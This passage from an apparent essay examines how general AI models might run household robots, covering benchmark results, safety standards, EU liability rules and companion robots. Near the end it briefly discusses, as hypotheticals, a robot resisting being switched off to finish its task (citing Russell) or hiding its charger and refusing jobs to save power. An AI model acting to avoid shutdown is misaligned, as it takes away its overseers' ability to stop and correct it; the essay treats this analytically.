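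Leet and colleagues also found that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't continue for long, since one more doubling from 48.4% would nearly reach the maximum. The lowest cost per subtask fell too, from $2.36 to $0.38 in about two months.

### Spills, jar lids and crowded shelves

The objects in Apple's real-world tests mostly stayed still on a table. Once AMP1 starts a movement, the model can't change it until the movement ends. A robot that worked this way could put away toys in an empty room, but if a toddler were nearby, it would need a separate, faster system to stop the arm.

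Walking requires even faster reactions. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot by direct control takes about 83 commands a second. General models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the simulation paused for each command, no model could get a fallen humanoid to stand. A humanoid like NEO would therefore need a specialised controller for its legs, whichever model was used to choose its chores.

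General models also struggle with physical contact. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks with real robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts when it only had to place or line up objects, but in 47.6% when it also had to control the robot's force, as in wiping a whiteboard or handling jelly. It never succeeded when the task additionally required changing grip or pushing repeatedly, as in unscrewing a bottle cap or sweeping up scattered blocks. There were only three attempts at each task, but 12 failures in a row on the hardest group suggest a serious problem. The two-fingered grippers are part of the cause, because a hand that could keep turning a cap wouldn't need to change its grip.

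Mistakes can also be expensive. Leet and colleagues report that another team stopped testing Astra on real robot arms after 33 trials because its unsafe commands had damaged the hardware.

Many of these tasks depend on vision, which is less reliable than the models' success at mathematics might suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and required a model to be right every time, and on that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

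Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary household scenes may be easier. But a robot has to interpret many images during a chore. If it interpreted each image correctly 97% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would get through 20 images without an error only 54% of the time. AMP1 does better because it often looks again.

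A robot can't correct a visual mistake by looking again if its model makes the same mistake each time. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) was whether two more books would fit on a shelf. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses at visual tasks that people find easy. A tidying robot with this problem might leave a pile of books on the floor beside a shelf with room for them.

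Renting a model also makes the robot maker dependent on the model's provider. In Apple's tests, Google's safety filter blocked requests during five of the 1,200 simulated attempts with Gemini, and those attempts ended early. If this happened in a home, the robot could stop partway through a task, and the household would find it hard to understand why.

### Small controllers from a large model

All of Apple's results are compatible with the view that robots will stay narrow. On this view, a maker will have the general model practise a chore and write a small program to do it, then put only that program in the robot. The maker will rent the general model during development, and the household will buy a robot built for specific tasks.

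Berman and colleagues found some support for this division of labour. When general models moved a simulated arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks. Models were much better at writing controllers for simple machines, and several wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for the whole test, which lasted nearly two seconds. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) uses AI agents to develop small robot policies. On real arms, the finished policies chose a movement ten times a second, far faster than a model that reasons before acting.

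Apple's experiments also suggest that a general model can turn much of what it learns into reusable code. After two rounds of practice on RoboDojo, the notes for 39 of the 42 tasks included a library of code, which halved the number of calls to the model. On another set of simulated tasks, a system that refined its program through practice succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 95.2% for AMP1. However, that system had practised on some of the arrangements used in the test, while AMP1 had no practice.

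This method could be very cheap. At $1.39 per attempt, 48 practice attempts would cost $67, or well under a cent per robot if the maker sold 100,000. Practice for real homes would have to cover much more variety, but even a thousand times as much practice would add only 67 cents to the price of each robot. A maker could therefore afford to add even rare chores one by one, but the robot itself could not handle a chore that the maker had left out.

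The small controllers would still fail in unexpected situations, such as when a new dishwasher has racks that fold differently. The robot could stop, ask its owner for help, or pay a dollar or two for the general model to inspect the racks and write new instructions. If the maker allows the robot to call the model from the kitchen, households will be buying access to general capability after all, even if the robot uses it only a few times a week.

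## What makers limit, leave out or imitate

Suppose general capability became so cheap that makers had no reason to leave it out of a household robot. They might still stop owners from using much of it, because a robot that makes a mistake can hurt someone. The earlier formula for whether an ability is worth adding can include this risk:

*wTh* > *p* + *qL*

As before, the left side is the value of the time the ability saves, and *p* is what it adds to the price. The new terms are *q*, the chance that the ability leads to an injury before the robot has paid for itself, and *L*, what an injury costs the maker.

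In the earlier example, a job that takes ten minutes a month was worth $95. If one robot in 10,000 hurts somebody while doing it, and each injury costs the maker $1 million, the expected cost is $100 per robot. The maker should block the job even if the ability is free. Laundry, worth $3,705, would justify the same risk. Cheaper computing reduces *p* but not *qL*, so rare and dangerous jobs are the most likely to stay blocked.

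### Hot, heavy and sharp objects

NEO already has limits of this kind. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* attributes these limits to several layers of safety systems. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention them and restrict buyers to "personal, domestic use". Buyers have to accept separate terms of sale before they pay the balance, and those may be more specific.

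The limits rule out a lot of housework. NEO can't do most cooking or any ironing because it can't handle hot things. It can't handle sharp things either, so it can't chop vegetables or clear up broken glass, and it would have to leave the knives when it loads the dishwasher. The weight limit probably matters less, since 1X lists a carrying capacity of 55 pounds.

Obeying such limits takes considerable ability. A pan looks much the same hot or cold, so the robot needs either a heat sensor or the knowledge that the pan has just been on the stove. A knife may be hidden under soapy water. A robot that does only a few chores could avoid most of these judgements, but one that takes any request has to make them constantly. Limits on use can therefore give a maker a reason to include more general capability, even though the owner sees less of it.

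### Standards for robots that can fall over

Makers can follow a published safety standard to show that a product is safe. The main one for household robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people, but excludes robot toys. It is written for robots used as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee, a condition that is hard to apply to a machine whose owner can ask for anything.

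A replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, reached the final-draft stage in 2026. It covers service robots in businesses as well as homes, including their physical contact with people. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update includes no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. If he is right, a maker could follow the standard and still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

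Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, point out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls on whatever is beneath it.

The average humanoid in their data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of gravity is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases

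*mgh* = 66 × 9.8 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules,

where *m* is its mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height of its centre of gravity. NEO weighs only 30 kilograms, so the same calculation gives about 250 joules, and its soft covering should spread the impact. A light, soft body reduces the danger of a fall whatever the robot is doing at the time, whereas a ban on hot pans prevents only burns and scalds.

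Prather and Keller call humanoids "generalists by design" and want new standards to classify them, test their stability and guide how they interact with people. They also warn that a lifelike body leads people to expect intelligence and emotional understanding that the robot doesn't have. A parent might leave a toddler with a robot because it talks sensibly about toddlers. Researchers have paid less attention to this kind of risk. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety.

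### Testing a list and testing an open-ended machine

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. In a home, most of those mistakes would be harmless, like a dropped sock. A safety test has to measure how often the dangerous ones happen.

If a robot has probability *r* of making a dangerous mistake on each attempt at a chore, its chance of making none in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *r* is below one in 1,000, a tester needs to see 2,995 attempts in a row without a dangerous mistake. A robot with ten chores would need about 30,000 attempts. If each attempt takes ten minutes, ten robots working around the clock could finish in three weeks. They would need more than two years to cover the 365 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 benchmark, and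 by then the maker would have updated the software many times.

A tester can't list every request an open-ended robot might receive, but could draw requests at random from those that households make. If the robot handled 2,995 of them safely, its average risk would probably be low, but the sample would miss many rare requests. A request that occurs once in every 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in the sample. But if 100,000 robots each received 100 requests a week, that request would come up 1,000 times a week.

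Another approach is to test limits that apply to every chore, such as how hard the robot can push or how quickly it stops when someone comes within reach. This suits a general robot much better because nobody has to list its chores. But these tests don't cover dangers that have little to do with force or speed, such as bringing someone the wrong pills.

A maker would probably combine the methods. It would test the physical limits once, launch with a menu of chores it had tested individually, and add others later. Buyers would see a narrow robot that got new features every few months, even if the robot could have attempted most of those chores from the start.

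### European rules and liability

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that it replaces a 2006 directive and covers software, autonomous systems and AI. A change that took effect in July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to this regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, so makers designing robots now don't know their final form.

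The regulation might not cover household robots at all, because it excludes household appliances that EU laws on electrical safety or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum is clearly an appliance, but a humanoid is less clearly one.

Where the regulation does apply, machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessment. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects changes to the high-risk category to raise the cost of these assessments, while makers of lower-risk machines can still assess their own. A maker can therefore save money by putting the emergency stop in simple, fixed software and using a general model only to plan and do the chores. This gives makers a reason to keep the safety system narrow, but not to keep the whole robot narrow.

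Makers also try to limit their liability for harm. 1X's pre-order terms cap its total liability at the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. That matters little before delivery, but a similar cap would be much harder to enforce afterwards. A visitor injured by NEO would never have agreed to it, and US commercial law presumes that limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods are unfair. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, says in one robot's manual that it isn't responsible for harm from uses that break the manual's rules. Such a disclaimer makes more sense for a robot with a few stated uses than for one advertised as able to do anything.

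The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, makes liability harder to avoid. An injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a robot picked up a dangerous habit in its owner's kitchen, its maker couldn't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. This is a good reason to train robots centrally and test each update, as in Drexler's model, instead of letting each one learn freely at home.

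### Why chatbots were not sold this way

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 with a single text box for uses as different as recipes and computer code. Customers found the uses themselves. OpenAI couldn't have tested them all, so it relied on general safety training and rules about what people may not do with the system. Removing abilities that a particular customer didn't need would have added work without adding revenue.

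Chatbots suggest that products can have abilities their buyers don't need. They are a less useful guide to what robots will be allowed to do, because people can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it but can't undo a robot's spill of boiling water.

Chatbots can also contribute to serious harm, and several families have sued chatbot companies after the suicides of teenagers. In November 2025 one of those companies, Character.AI, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It restricted access without building a less capable model.

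Household robots may end up able to talk about many subjects but restricted in what they can handle. 1X's NEO is already close to this. Its built-in language model answers questions about history or recipes, but 1X limits what the robot can pick up.

### The case against motives and feelings

Safety rules may give a maker a reason to restrict a capable robot, but they don't determine whether the maker would want it to have motives or feelings. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help but also obedient, though "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek slave who ended up controlling his less intelligent Roman master.

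A household robot could face a mild version of this conflict. If its owner told it to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, a good robot would refuse. To do so, it would need some chemistry and a rule against poisoning people, but no wish to be free. Drexler's distinction between skills and motives therefore answers much of Wiener's worry about chores. The distinction is less reassuring when the instruction is as broad as "run the house", because the robot then has to decide what its owner wants.

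John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought makers could choose which mental traits to include. In *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1995), he argued that robots would need to know some things about their own minds, such as what they know and intend to do. But he opposed giving them human-like emotions, which he didn't expect to arise unless somebody designed them. He also predicted that if robots looked sad, bored or angry, people, starting with children, would treat them as persons, and he thought human society was "complicated enough already."

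McCarthy later wrote a short story, *The Robot and the Baby* (2001), in which makers give household robots a spider-like body and an unpleasant metallic voice so that nobody becomes attached to them. One robot works for a mother who neglects her baby. It calculates that the baby may die without love, so it successfully imitates a loving person, although it feels nothing.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be property that nobody mistakes for a person. People design robots, so they can choose not to build ones that anyone has moral obligations to. She suggested backing up a robot's memory, for example, so that nobody feels obliged to rescue it from a fire. She also worried that treating robots as persons would let their makers and owners avoid responsibility for what the robots do.

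The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion in *What Can We Do?* (2019). He argued that the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that people need AI to provide intelligent tools with no rights and no feelings to hurt. He also objected to human-like touches that hide a machine's limitations, and considered them a form of false advertising. This goes further than the economic argument, which gives makers no reason to avoid imitation if buyers like it.

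Companies can ignore Bryson and Dennett's advice about what to build, but the philosopher Susan Schneider gives them a selfish reason to follow it. In *Artificial You* (2019), she suggests that a company with conscious machines could face accusations of slavery and demands to outlaw the work it built them to do. A robot would also be less useful to a household that felt guilty about resetting or reselling it.

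These reasons seem strong, but they could also lead a company to avoid finding out whether its robots are conscious. Training a robot to deny having feelings would be cheaper than making sure it has none, and would prevent many of the same complaints.

### A market for digital minds

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company called Blue Gamma sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from their owners. They begin like clever young animals and grow up slowly over many years. A toy company makes a robot body that lets them visit the physical world. When their virtual world becomes obsolete, the remaining owners need money to move them to a new one.

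| Possible buyer | What it wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary owners | An entertaining pet that learns | Most lose interest, and Blue Gamma closes |
| A few devoted owners | A continuing relationship | They keep caring for their digients but can't afford the move |
| Exponential Appliances, which makes household robots | A very capable product | It isn't interested in digients that need years of care and may have rights |
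| Binary Desire, which sells sexual companions | Digients that can form real attachments | It is willing to pay |

The household-robot company behaves as the economic argument predicts. It would like robots that are as competent as people, without owing them what it would owe people. But another company will pay to give its robots an inner life, because its customers want something that can really care about them.

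The market in Chiang's story depends on the assumption that a mind can only be raised through years of experience with people, which now looks doubtful. Today's general models acquired much of their conversational ability from text in far less time, and a company can copy a finished model as often as it likes. The story may therefore overstate the cost of a human-like companion. Real attachment may still require those years of experience, since nobody knows whether training on text can produce it.

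### Traits that nobody asked for

McCarthy expected that robots would have emotions only if people deliberately designed them in. This is less convincing now that developers train models on vast amounts of human writing instead of specifying each trait. The robot vacuum that produced pages of comic despair about its charger shows that at least the display of human-like emotion can appear without anyone planning it.

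Some researchers expected robots to have emotions, not just display them. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981) that an intelligent robot with several goals and limited time needs mechanisms that interrupt what it is doing when something more urgent happens, and that these mechanisms can produce emotions. A household robot would need such a mechanism to drop the laundry when a toddler is near the stairs. Calling the robot's reaction fear seems premature, unless the resulting state lasted and affected what the robot did for the rest of the afternoon.

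A robot could also acquire a motive as a means to an end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The robot doesn't need feelings to reason this way. Whether a real robot would act on this reasoning depends on how its maker trained it, and makers have good reason to train robots to stop when told.

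NEO already plugs itself in when its battery runs low. This serves the same purpose as hunger, but a simple rule about the battery level could produce it. It would be better evidence of a motive if a robot hid its charger, or refused unrelated jobs to save power after somebody told it not to. Such behavior would count against the forecast that no consumer robot will have human-like cognition, even if no buyer had wanted it.

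### Companions on sale

Some buyers want a robot that seems like a person. Realbotix, a company in Las Vegas, opened preorders in November 2026 for four tabletop robots called Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar. *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026) describes them as essentially torsos without arms, so they can't do housework. *Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) presents them as friends instead of servants. Owners pay for the interaction by subscription, and the first limited batch will ship in 2027, according to MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026).

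The robots in Realbotix's Echo range, which will cost from $12,000 to $60,000, connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Geekweek Interia's *ChatGPT dostał ludzką twarz. Za tego robota zapłacisz 237 tys. zł*. Realbotix adds a face, a voice and a character, but doesn't need to develop an artificial mind for the robots.

The character costs very little to run. Suppose a robot gives 120 replies in an hour, each 100 tokens long, and the owner's side of each exchange takes another 50. The model is also given a 1,000-token description of the sort of person to imitate. At the prices given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, the hour would cost about 58 cents, including three cents for the description but excluding the conversion between speech and text. Having the same model move a robot arm costs about $18 an hour, around 30 times as much.

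UBTech is also selling companion robots for people who are lonely or need help with their mental well-being, according to *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale* (Kenney, 2026). *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the company designed its U1 robots to learn routines, recognise emotions and hold natural conversations, and that it envisions custom versions with a particular person's face and voice. A widow could find a robot that looked and sounded like her late husband deeply convincing, even though it contained no copy of his brain.

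Robots for chores can also have a personality. Tuesday Labs' Voxel Series-1 would tidy rooms, find lost belongings and water plants. The company hopes to deliver it in the United States in 2028 for about $20,000. Edwards (2026), in *I want this droid butler*, calls the robot "characterful" and describes its boxy body and small pixelated eyes. Designers can give a robot this charm with a screen and a plastic body.

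NEO also has a companion mode, in which it tells jokes and stories and remembers its owner. Its "Emotive Ear Rings" have a name that suggests feelings, but they work much like ordinary indicator lights, showing the battery level among other things.

There is still little evidence of demand. Realbotix and Tuesday Labs have yet to deliver these models, and Jibo and Moxie failed earlier, which shows that people can like a robot's personality without supporting a business. But the maker of a chore robot needs very few extra sales to recover the cost of a friendly voice.

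### Talking toys and rules for companions

AI toys use the same method at a much lower price. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2025 the consumer group US PIRG found that it told testers where to find knives, explained how to light a match and discussed sex. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale within weeks. The bear had these unwanted abilities because they came with the general model, and FoloToy's restrictions failed to block them.

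Several governments regulate how such products present themselves. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires regular reminders for adults too.

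California's law exempts voice-controlled devices that don't maintain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A vacuum that takes spoken commands should qualify, but a humanoid that remembers its owner's troubles and tells bedtime stories probably wouldn't, even if its maker sold it to do laundry. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A new European toy safety regulation will apply from August 2030.

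These rules mostly concern what users believe and how conversations affect them. A company can comply without knowing whether its product feels anything. So although the rules may make a product's display of feelings more honest, they provide little evidence about whether the product has any.

### Forecasting display and possession separately

A forecast that robots will seem human needs its own test. One such forecast is that by the end of 2036, a consumer robot on general sale will have a personality convincing enough that at least half of its regular users believe it has some feelings. Independent researchers could settle this by surveying users, without examining the robot's software.

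That forecast will very probably come true. In a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, which had no face and mostly communicated by text. Today's models are much better at conversation. The main uncertainty is whether lawsuits or new laws will lead companies to deliberately make their robots less convincing, as McCarthy's fictional makers did.

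The survey result wouldn't count against the forecast that no consumer robot will have human-like cognition. Users can be wrong about a robot's feelings in either direction, since a company can program it to profess love to keep a subscriber or to deny all feeling to avoid a scandal. Settling the forecast would still require examining the robot's software.
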